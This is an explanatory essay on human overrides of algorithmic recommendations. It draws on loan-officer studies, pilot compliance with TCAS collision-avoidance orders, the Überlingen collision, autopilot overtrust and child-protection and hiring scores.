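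When a loan officer overrides the model to approve a loan, the lender can check the decision by seeing whether the borrower repays, but it can't check an override that refused a loan because there is no repayment to observe. Many lenders reward officers for making loans, which often gives the officers an incentive to be lenient, whereas bail judges have a reason to err toward harshness.

### How often officers approve what the model rejects

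In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. Loan officers made all the lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back to review the model's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the model could no longer offset high risks by charging more. The company also wanted to reach borrowers with less informative records.

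The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. It suggests an amount, rate and length even when it recommends rejection. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

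The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, 60.9% of which the model had recommended rejecting. That figure is a share of approved loans, not of all applications, so it can't be used alone to calculate how often officers overrode the model's rejections. Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping data on applicants it turns down, so nobody can count the rejections that officers upheld. If officers upheld as many rejections as they reversed, they overrode half of them, but if they upheld ten times as many, they overrode about 9%.

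The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject an applicant the model accepts, though they may change the terms. Across all approved loans, officers set an average limit of CNY 161,846, compared with the model's 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers about 25 months instead of 17. Changing the terms is also an override, so the total share of loans with an override must be higher than 60.9%.

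### Did the officers add value?

The average loan earned CNY 13,153 on the officers' terms, compared with an estimated CNY 12,109 on the model's, so officers seem to have raised profit by about 9%. Chen and colleagues report that the officers' decisions raised profit on 57% of loans and lowered it on the other 43%.

The first figure comes from payment records. For each sum a borrower drew, the researchers added up the payments, including any money recovered after a default, discounted them to their value on the day of the loan, and subtracted the sum lent. The second figure is an estimate, because nobody borrowed on the model's terms. The researchers assumed that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would have drawn proportionally less and been just as likely to default. For loans the model rejected, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's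 average interest rate.

One of their examples shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. The model recommended a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved CNY 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew CNY 100,000, and the company earned CNY 5,933. Because the model's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed that the borrower would have drawn only CNY 50,000 on the model's terms, for a profit of CNY 3,491. By this measure, the officer's changes added CNY 2,442 in profit, or 2.44% of the sum borrowed.

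But the borrower drew exactly 100,000, which the model's limit would also have allowed. If the borrower had drawn the same sum at the model's higher rate, the profit would have doubled to 6,982, and the officer's terms would have cost the company 1,049. The researchers defend their assumption by pointing out that borrowers with higher limits borrow more, even after adjusting for borrowers' characteristics. But that could also happen because officers give higher limits to people who want to borrow more.

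Lending more also adds value almost automatically in this calculation. If a loan is profitable and the chance of default doesn't depend on its size, a loan twice as large earns twice as much. On at least a quarter of the loans, officers approved five or more times the amount the model recommended. Differences in the amount alone account for about 37% of the variation in the officers' contribution. Approving a borrower the model had rejected also seems to add value, but not once the researchers account for the amount, interest rate and repayment period.

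The treatment of rejected applicants also puts the model at a disadvantage. A credit model rejects people mainly because they seem likely to default, but the calculation assumes that the replacement borrower would have defaulted just as often as the person the model rejected. It therefore leaves out the benefit of avoiding bad risks. The calculation also limits the replacement loan to the amount the model suggested, even if the officer lent several times as much. The rest of the money earns no profit in the comparison, although the company could presumably have lent it too.

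Defaults matter less here than they would at most lenders. About 16% of the borrowers were ever more than ten days late with a payment, which the company counts as a default, but it nearly always recovers at least the sum it lent. Its collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, and China has no personal bankruptcy. The researchers also found similar results on what helps and hurts officers' decisions when they excluded the defaulted loans. This partly addresses the concern about default risk, but it can't show whether the model was right to reject the people who defaulted.

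The comparison omits applicants whom the model accepted but an officer refused, and this omission matters. There may be few such applicants, but they include any whose fraud the officer noticed and the model missed. The comparison also omits applicants whom both rejected, but this does not bias it, because the two decisions were the same.

The 9% gain is therefore weak evidence that officers choose borrowers or terms better than the model. It also leaves out the officers' salaries. The study gives better evidence about which of the officers' decisions were better than others, because many of the same errors affect all the loans.

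### Interviews, personal ties and tired officers

Chen and colleagues looked for loan features that went with a larger or smaller contribution from the officer. They took some of these features from the officers' written reasons. Three assistants labeled 2,000 of the written reasons by topic, and the researchers used the labels to train a language model to sort the rest. The table shows how much each feature changed the officer's contribution, in yuan per 100 yuan borrowed. On July 1, 2024, the company changed how it evaluated officers, so the table also shows each half of the year separately.

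| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Whole year | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment covered the business's prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment covered support from family | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
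| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for data the model already had | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
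| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

The top five rows cover private information, which the lending literature calls soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model given only the debts might have treated them as a sign of trouble. When an officer recorded that the borrower's family would provide support, the officer's contribution was CNY 460 higher on a loan of 100,000.

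Personal ties hurt officers' decisions more than any of this information helped. The company assigns applications at random, so an officer gets a borrower from the same province only by chance. When that happened, the officer's contribution was CNY 1,000 lower on a loan of 100,000, even though a shared origin might have helped the officer judge the borrower. The most likely explanation is favoritism. Officers also did worse with applications from remote provinces. They seldom visit the employees who prepare those applications and may not notice when the employees hide a borrower's problems.

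Approval targets seem to have hurt as well. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in a meeting room. Officers who had approved fewer loans so far that day than was typical a week earlier made worse decisions, presumably because they were trying to catch up.

The researchers interpret two of the other rows as signs of algorithm aversion. One officer told them that ten years of experience gave officers better judgment than the model. Asking for a bank statement that the model has already processed could reflect distrust, but it could also be a sensible check on a puzzling case. The effect of these requests also becomes too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers consider all 12 features together. A borrower's having other loans is even weaker evidence of the officer's attitude, because such cases are complicated and officers may simply handle complicated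 cases badly.

The 12 features, together with the month, the industry and the officer's identity, explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so a manager couldn't use them to tell good overrides from bad ones with much confidence. The evidence of harm is firmer than the evidence of benefit. When the researchers assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same sum on the model's terms, up to the model's limit, only two of the five kinds of private information still had a clear effect, while personal ties, remote areas, approval pressure and loans elsewhere all still lowered the officers' contribution.

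### What pay does to overrides

Until July 2024, the company had no formal system for evaluating officers, who received a salary and a bonus. From then on, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's approvals from the previous 12 months.

After the change, the disadvantage of having a loan officer and borrower from the same province shrank by about four fifths, and most of the disadvantage of remote applications disappeared. Information about family support and business prospects became more valuable. An officer who will be penalized for defaults has a reason to ask harder questions of a borrower from the same province, and to find out whether the borrower's son really intends to pay.

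Other problems grew. Being behind on approvals did more harm than before, which is unsurprising because the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation. Decisions at peak hours had been no worse than others in the first half of the year, but now cost CNY 600 on a loan of CNY 100,000, perhaps because more careful work left officers more tired. Officers also did worse when they asked for data the model already had, so making them responsible for results may have encouraged them to trust their own judgment too much.

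These are before-and-after comparisons, and the new evaluation covered all the officers at once. Around the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds customers, which could also have weakened the pressure to help colleagues close a deal.

An earlier experiment at one of the largest American banks is better evidence on pay, because only some officers changed to a new pay system. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examined more than 30,000 small business loan applications handled by more than 130 officers in New England in 2004 and 2005. In January 2005, the bank cut the salaries of about half of these officers by 20% and added a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. The bank chose these officers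 according to which of two old personnel computer systems held their records. This was not random, but the two groups had handled similar applications in similar ways the year before.

The bank wanted officers to go out and find new customers. Applications did not increase noticeably, but officers on the new plan made 31% more loans from them, and the loans were 15% larger. They lent 17.4% of their borrowers more than requested, compared with about 3.5% for other officers. Defaults rose by 24%. The bank had intended to extend the plan to everyone in 2006, but canceled it when the risk department reported the defaults.

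The new loans looked as good on paper as the old ones. Officers at this bank rated each applicant's risk from 1 to 10, based partly on an interview. Under a fixed salary, each extra point of risk lowered the chance of approval by about 2.4 percentage points. With the bonus, the drop was only 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The weight officers gave to outside credit scores nearly doubled. Their average risk ratings stayed about the same, so the officers seem to have still noticed bad signs but ignored them.

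In this case the harm came from officers deferring too much to credit scores. Officers who hear something worrying about an applicant with a good score should refuse or reduce the loan, but the bonus scheme meant that doing so cost them money. A bank that looked only for officers who had approved applicants with poor scores would have missed the problem. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, but this safeguard evidently didn't prevent the rise in defaults.

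The credit scores also stopped predicting which of the bonus officers' borrowers would default. They still worked for loans of the usual size, but not for amounts beyond the range in the bank's past data. An officer can therefore make the model's risk estimate unreliable by changing the size of a loan. Agarwal and Ben-David also found that the larger loans contributed to the extra defaults. This is a reason to doubt the Chinese study's assumption that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the model's smaller loans. If smaller loans are safer, the study's estimate of the model's profit, 12,109, is too low.

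### A slider for the credit limit

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when a lender simply gives people more freedom to override, which neither pay study shows. The test involved 428 companies that sell goods on credit. Each company used Credit2B, a service that scores customers from 0 to 100 with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each.

On November 30, 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies got a slider next to each recommended limit. They could move it toward "conservative" or "aggressive" and were instructed to do so if they had private information about the customer. The other companies saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

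Staff at companies without the slider could also depart from the model, within their employers' rules, so the experiment compares different amounts of discretion rather than people with a machine. Across the sample, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average, though about a quarter of loans matched it almost exactly. Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so the researchers inferred slider use from the amounts lent. The gap between the amount lent and the recommended limit grew 18% more among companies with the slider. Their total lending did not change noticeably, but they made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and moved credit toward customers with lower scores.

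Over the next two months, the share of credit that became overdue fell by 13% more at companies with the slider than at the others. Fewer of their debts went to collection agencies, and their customers' scores from a separate credit bureau improved by two or three points more. Giving these lenders more discretion improved their results even though they moved money to customers the model rated as riskier.

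All the improvement came from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private firms that used Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. A plausible reason is that the model had enough data on those firms, while a supplier who talks to a small customer every week knows things about it that aren't in any database. The researchers did not register these subgroups in advance, which makes a chance finding more likely, although earlier research gave them good reason to look at firms with little public information.

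The slider had the opposite effect on repayment when several suppliers competed for the same customer. Companies that had it took more risk with those customers, who then paid less reliably. This need not have been a mistake, because a supplier also profits from the goods it sells and may accept some late payments to win an order. Costello and colleagues report that orders rose by 68% more at companies with the slider. That figure is hard to accept as stated, because total credit barely moved and the order data come partly from customers' own projections. The general point is still reasonable, because the model predicted only late payment, while the people using it also cared about sales. Some of their overrides would therefore look wrong if judged only on late payment, even though they made sense given those broader goals.

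### Disagreeing at the right time

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026) reports an experiment that tested whether seeing a model's reasons helps loan evaluators choose when to disagree with it. Evaluators first made their own decision, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final one. The experiment varied how much information they had about the applicant and whether they could see the reasons for the recommendation. It did not vary whether they were encouraged to question AI, although *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, in Arizona State University's ASU News, describes it as showing that officers do better when they are.

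The final decisions were better than either the evaluators' first decisions or the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm was already very accurate, and Tian Lu told ASU News that the improvement came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Most of these corrections were approvals of qualified applicants whom the lender would otherwise have rejected, and they did not significantly increase bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too often made the results worse, as expected when the algorithm is usually right.

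Overrides were best when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or its conclusion. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing mostly favorable facts about them. General differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better results.

Showing evaluators the reasons helped only when they had plenty of information about the applicant, and it made their final decisions worse when they had little. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's research page, describes another microloan experiment with a similar result. People reduced defaults below the algorithm's level when they had both extensive information and explanations, but not when they had explanations alone. An explanation is probably useful when the reviewer can check it against something else. Otherwise it may only make the recommendation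 more persuasive or give the reviewer a poor reason to reject it.

The same page describes an experiment that comes closer to urging officers to question the AI. Microloan evaluators were told that they were the main authority and the AI was there to assist them. They processed information more deeply and felt more responsible for the result, but the summary reports only that their decisions got no worse.

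Applicants' use of AI may also remove some of the information that makes evaluators' overrides useful. In another experiment described on the page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model's help. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that their style no longer helped evaluators tell good borrowers from bad ones. Evaluators put in less effort and approved fewer people, and the loans they made performed worse. An interview is harder to polish this way than a written application, but applicants can still rehearse for it with an AI.

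### Removing the officer

These experiments kept a person in charge of the final decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) instead compared human underwriting of car loans with full automation. It found that, across 140,000 randomly assigned applications, loans underwritten by the machine earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by people. The machine's loans had higher interest rates but still defaulted 6.8% less often.

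The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans. Their results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This fits the Chinese data, in which officers did worst with borrowers who had several loans. A case can be hard because there are many numbers to combine or because there are hardly any. People seem to be at a disadvantage in the first situation, and can have an advantage in the second if they know the borrower. This difference may reconcile these findings with the slider experiment, in which people helped most with the customers who were hardest to assess.

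Incentives also played a part. Chen and colleagues explain that the underwriters had a reason to offer cheap loans to win business. Indarte (2021), discussing the study, points out that people underperformed the machine most where they had the most to gain from manipulating the decision. The human underwriters' lower profits therefore reflect their employer's pay policy as well as their ability, and a lender with better incentives might see a smaller gap.

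The car loan experiment also doesn't show that human review makes a model worse, because its underwriters decided loans themselves instead of reviewing the machine's decisions. To measure the value of overrides, the lender would have needed a third group of applications, for which underwriters saw the machine's decision and could change it.

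## Pilots and cockpit automation

When a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb, an airline pilot has about five seconds to begin, whereas the loan officers in Zhejiang talked with each applicant for about half an hour. The pilot may refuse only if climbing would endanger the aircraft, yet pilots often fail to follow the system's instructions exactly.

### How the system works

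Most airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and checks every second whether any is on a collision course. It first issues a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the crew to look outside. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which is in effect an order, such as "Climb, climb" or "Level off, level off". If both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets an upward order and the other a downward one.

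IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization, published guidance on responding to TCAS orders in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). Pilots should react within 5 seconds, or 2.5 if TCAS changes an earlier order. They must obey even if a controller has told them to do something else or they think they can see the other aircraft. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take precedence over TCAS.

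Pilots have some information that TCAS lacks. Suppose an airliner is climbing fast toward 34,000 feet, where its crew will level off, and another is cruising at 35,000. TCAS has no data on the planned level-off, so it projects the climb forward, predicts a collision and instructs the crew to level off immediately. The crew may know there is no danger, but the rule still requires them to obey.

### What the radar data show

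In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit their TCAS orders to the ground, so the researchers could compare each order with what the aircraft did next. They assessed 1,032 orders that lasted at least 8 seconds and were the first an aircraft received in an encounter.

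Crews followed 38% of these orders. In 24% of cases the response was too weak, in 34% it was in the opposite direction, and in 5% it was excessive. These figures come from a strict method that checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed 8 seconds after the order.

This test can fail a pilot who responds correctly. Aircraft that received level-off orders were often climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. A pilot who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react, then changes vertical speed at the expected rate for 3 seconds, can reduce the climb or descent rate by only about 1,450 feet per minute. An aircraft that was climbing at 2,100 feet per minute would still be climbing at 650 feet per minute.

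Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a more lenient method. It checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical speed as much as a pilot with normal reactions could have managed, and it counts a response as opposite only if the change was in the wrong direction. The table combines their counts for the three main types of order, measured 8 seconds after each order.

| Order | Number | Followed (strict) | Opposite (strict) | Followed (lenient) | Too weak (lenient) | No response (lenient) | Opposite (lenient) |
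|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0.1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

The strict method counted 315 responses to level-off orders as opposite, and the lenient method counted one. Most of these crews were leveling off, but later than TCAS had ordered. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the study's first edition, had described them as increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it, but the later analysis shows that they almost never did.

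Allowing more time also increases compliance mainly for level-off orders. Among orders that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% counted as followed after 12 seconds under the strict method, and 17% counted as drawing an opposite response. Compliance with level-off orders rose from 43% to 63%, but compliance with climb orders stayed at about 21%. Excessive responses rose from 5% to 11%.

Both methods show problems with how crews respond to climb and descend orders. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb order after 8 seconds, none was following it 4 seconds later, although 13 of the orders had ended by then. Crews in level flight did worst, failing to respond to 24 of 38 climb or descend orders.

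Other accounts of the study give different figures, usually because they use a different edition, method or group of pilots. Drozdowski and Michalski's article reports that crews did not follow 58% of orders or flew in the opposite direction, the sum of the strict method's "too weak" and "opposite" categories. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports 1,184 orders and 33% opposite responses because it used the first edition, before the researchers removed duplicates. Airbus Safety First's *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews reacted correctly in 58.7% of cases. That figure seems to cover only airline crews, who followed 59% of orders by the lenient method, compared with 40% for business jet crews.

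Crews did not follow 62% of the orders by the strict method and 45% by the lenient one. The share falls to about 10% if a weak or excessive response in the right direction counts as following.

The data provide some evidence that obeying the orders increases separation. Among aircraft that came close to each other after a single climb order, the 17 whose crews did not respond passed an average of 297 feet above or below the other aircraft, and one passed within 24 feet. The average was 625 feet when the crew obeyed, but there were only two such cases. For level-off orders, responses that the strict method classed as "opposite" often ended with plenty of separation, presumably because the crews leveled off where they had already planned to.

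### Why crews depart from an order

Radar data can't distinguish a refusal from a slow or mistaken response, so the override rate for these orders is probably well below 45%.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) is based on a survey answered by about 3,800 pilots from 90 countries, 36% of whom had received a TCAS order in the previous five years. They reported at least 2,048 orders and said they either did not follow or did not precisely follow at least 229 of them (about 11%).

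The most common reason, given in 45% of 131 answers, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. Another 15% said the order ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. Fewer than 5% said they distrusted TCAS, and fewer than 4% said a controller had told them to do something else.

A pilot looking out the window has information that the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, lacks, but it is less reliable than it feels. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft and has little time to judge its path. *TCAS RA Survey*, a page on the safety site SKYbrary, describes a 2011 incident in which a Finnair crew ignored an order to climb and kept descending with the other aircraft in sight. The other crew had obeyed an order to descend, so TCAS had to reverse that order and direct them to climb.

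Visual contact probably doesn't explain most of the poor compliance in the radar data. Pilots reported that 46% of the orders they didn't follow came below 3,000 feet, where other aircraft are easier to see. But by the strict method, crews followed only 4 of 28 climb orders above 29,000 feet.

The survey may also have missed many weak responses, because a pilot who reacted too gently could sincerely remember obeying. A simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), supports this. Pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an order's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

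Bad wording caused some of the worst responses. An earlier version of TCAS used the phrase "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" for up to two thirds of its orders. The phrase always meant to reduce vertical speed, but many pilots increased it. The current version says "Level off, level off."

Useless pop-ups may teach doctors to dismiss medication warnings, but few pilots get enough needless level-off orders to form a habit of ignoring TCAS. Drozdowski and Michalski found only one order for every 6,567 flight hours.

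### The Überlingen collision

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to Learmount in FlightGlobal, they obeyed within 7 seconds. The plane's automated collision-avoidance system, TCAS, then issued an instruction to climb.

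*View of the events (last minute)*, a timeline by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU), includes the conversation in the Tupolev's cockpit. One crew member said of the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), "It says 'climb'". Another said that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew continued to do so. The 757's crew had received the matching TCAS order to descend and followed it immediately. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS order to increase their climb. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

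The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the 757 stayed level, but TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. Either plan would probably have worked if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided. The Tupolev's crew had a reason to trust the controller, who could see both aircraft on radar, but they did not know that TCAS had told the other crew to descend.

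When two crews have to act together, following the same source is more important than picking the better one. TCAS is the more practical choice in the last seconds because it updates every second and the two aircraft's units coordinate without anyone speaking on the radio.

The investigators mainly blamed failures in air traffic control and ambiguous rules on the use of TCAS. FlightGlobal quotes their conclusion that following a TCAS order is the only procedure the system's design allows. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the UN's aviation agency and national authorities then decided that TCAS orders take precedence over controllers' instructions.

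EUROCONTROL was already preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) when the collision happened. In it, Law urged all crews to follow TCAS orders and described five events in which a poor response had reduced safety, including one in which a controller's instruction contradicted the order.

The stricter rule has not prevented every repeat. In June 2011 a Hahn Air crew over Switzerland received a climb order but followed a controller's clearance to descend. They passed another airliner with 50 feet of vertical separation and about 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. Both pilots were experienced managers at the airline, and investigators could not explain why they had followed the controller.

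Engineers have also made TCAS better at coping with crews who disobey. The current version can detect that one aircraft is not responding correctly and reverse the other aircraft's order. It does this only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first order and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. The other crew must still obey both the first order and its reversal in quick succession.

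### Autopilots that fly the order

Pilots normally switch off the autopilot and fly a TCAS order by hand, but Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies it for them. The autopilot moves to the required vertical speed, usually with a margin of 200 feet per minute, and guides the aircraft back to its selected altitude once the order ends. The pilots watch and can take over at any time, and they must do so if the autopilot fails to hold the required speed.

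*SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from Europe's air traffic research program SESAR, argues for extending this mode to all aircraft with TCAS, because pilots' responses often don't exactly match those the system was designed for. All Airbus A350s and A380s have the mode, but according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, another SKYbrary page, it was active on only about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft in September 2021.

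Airbus Safety First reports that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of TCAS orders, based on more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. Those flights probably produced few orders, only about 160 if they averaged eight hours and had orders as often as flights in Europe. The figure also measures whether crews trusted the autopilot, not how accurately it flew. Still, leaving the autopilot on removes the delays and weak responses that make up most of the non-compliance in the radar data.

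Simulator evidence is mixed. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic execution made full compliance more common, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which an aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have taken over because the autopilot seemed to be flying them toward the other aircraft.

Airbus has also tried to prevent needless orders. When a traffic advisory sounds close to the aircraft's target altitude, another autopilot function slows the climb or descent early, so that TCAS doesn't order a level-off. This solves the problem of private information without an override, because the autopilot uses the target altitude, which isn't available to TCAS.

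### Trusting the automation too much

When an autopilot flies the aircraft, the pilot's job is to monitor it, and pilots sometimes monitor badly. In February 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was at ground level. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, reduced the engines to idle as if the aircraft were landing. The three pilots noticed the falling speed only when the aircraft was about to stall. The aircraft crashed, and nine people died. In July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Boeing 777 landing in San Francisco believed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed when it wasn't. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three people died.

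These accidents show that several trained pilots can miss an automation failure together. They don't show how often this happens, because flights on which a crew catches the problem seldom lead to an investigation. Researchers can count both catches and misses by planting errors in a simulator. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message while their other instruments showed a healthy engine. All of them shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. The result for one planted message can't establish how often pilots catch automation errors in general.

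Pilots can also fail to notice that automation isn't protecting them. TCAS has a setting that shows nearby aircraft but gives no instructions for avoiding them. It is meant for situations such as an engine failure. In two weeks of data on 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 (0.6%) that used this setting for at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet. They believe most of these crews selected it by mistake, though technical faults may explain some cases. The mistake is easy to miss because other aircraft still appear on the display.

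This kind of failure is less likely with TCAS orders than with an autothrottle. An order is loud and rare and requires one action over a few seconds, whereas an autothrottle runs quietly for hours and may give no clear signal when it stops doing what the crew expects. But a crew that obeys every order will also obey wrong ones, so the case for obedience depends on how rare those are.

### When binding deference makes sense

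Always following a system is better than reviewing its output if reviewers would introduce more errors than they fixed. A pilot with five seconds to respond to a TCAS instruction is unlikely to recognize a wrong one and can easily misjudge a right one.

The rule is justified partly because the pilot's choice also affects another aircraft; time pressure alone wouldn't be enough. The other crew may be maneuvering on the assumption that this pilot will obey, so an override can make the other crew's correct response dangerous.

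TCAS also has a narrow task. It issues one of a few possible instructions for changing an aircraft's vertical speed to avoid a collision, so regulators can list most of the exceptions in advance.

TCAS has also been tested for a long time. Version 7.0 came out in 1999, and years of monitoring revealed the confusing "adjust" order and a weakness in how the system reversed its orders. Version 7.1 corrected both. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, uses more advanced methods to work out the best orders, but engineers do this in advance and store the results in a table, which they can test before any aircraft carries it.

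Advice from a general-purpose AI model seldom meets these conditions. Judges, doctors and loan officers usually have at least a few minutes to decide, and when they don't, the cause is often staffing, which their employer could change. A doctor who rejects a model's diagnosis rarely makes it dangerous for another doctor to accept one. The model may also advise on almost anything, so nobody can list the exceptions in advance. Its developer may replace it within months, before anyone has measured how often it is wrong in a particular job.

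Higher accuracy would give people more reason to defer to a model even when they have plenty of time and no need to coordinate. But someone would first have to measure the model's accuracy on the cases in question, and keep checking it as the model and the cases changed. People could have more reason to defer to a narrow AI system that had passed such tests than to a general one.

Even the TCAS rule lets pilots refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft, and separate stall and terrain alarms help them recognize one. A doctor required to follow an AI model "unless it would be dangerous" would usually have no such alarm, and would have to judge the model's advice to know whether the exception applied.

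## What predicts a useful disagreement

Outside the cockpit, most institutions let people reject the software's advice, so they need to know when people are right to reject it. They can't learn this from a high override rate alone, since it may only mean that little of the advice was relevant, as with medication warnings.

*Beyond AI advice* distinguishes people's ability to judge whether advice is right from their general willingness to accept it. Suppose an AI disagrees with a reviewer in 100 cases and is right in 60 of them. If the reviewer rejects its answers at random, about 40% of the overrides will be right, whether there are 10 overrides or 90. If the reviewer instead rejects 20 of the 60 right answers and 30 of the 40 wrong ones, 60% of the overrides will be right. Many of the factors researchers have studied have a clearer effect on people's willingness to accept advice than on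 their ability to judge it.

### Information the system lacks

Some loan officers improved on a credit model with the help of information it lacked, and such information seems to explain much of the advantage of the better bail judges. Two recent trials in child protection also kept people in charge of decisions for which they had information the algorithm lacked.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of about five social workers who met each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The score used past child welfare records to predict whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The teams also had the caller's account of what had just happened, which the score did not use.

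Children whose cases came with a score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse alone, but the law did not allow them to test this directly.

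*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score did provide more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. So a score can help whether or not people act more often on the highest scores. Neither trial had a group of workers without private information, so neither can show how much of the benefit came from that information.

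Taking decisions away from people can also reveal what they knew. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. When the algorithm replaced the managers, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points, presumably because the managers had information about their analysts that the algorithm lacked.

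### Hiring managers who overrode a test

People who override often believe they have useful private information, but they can be wrong. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hire for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

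The test was useful. Half of these workers left within about three months, and workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

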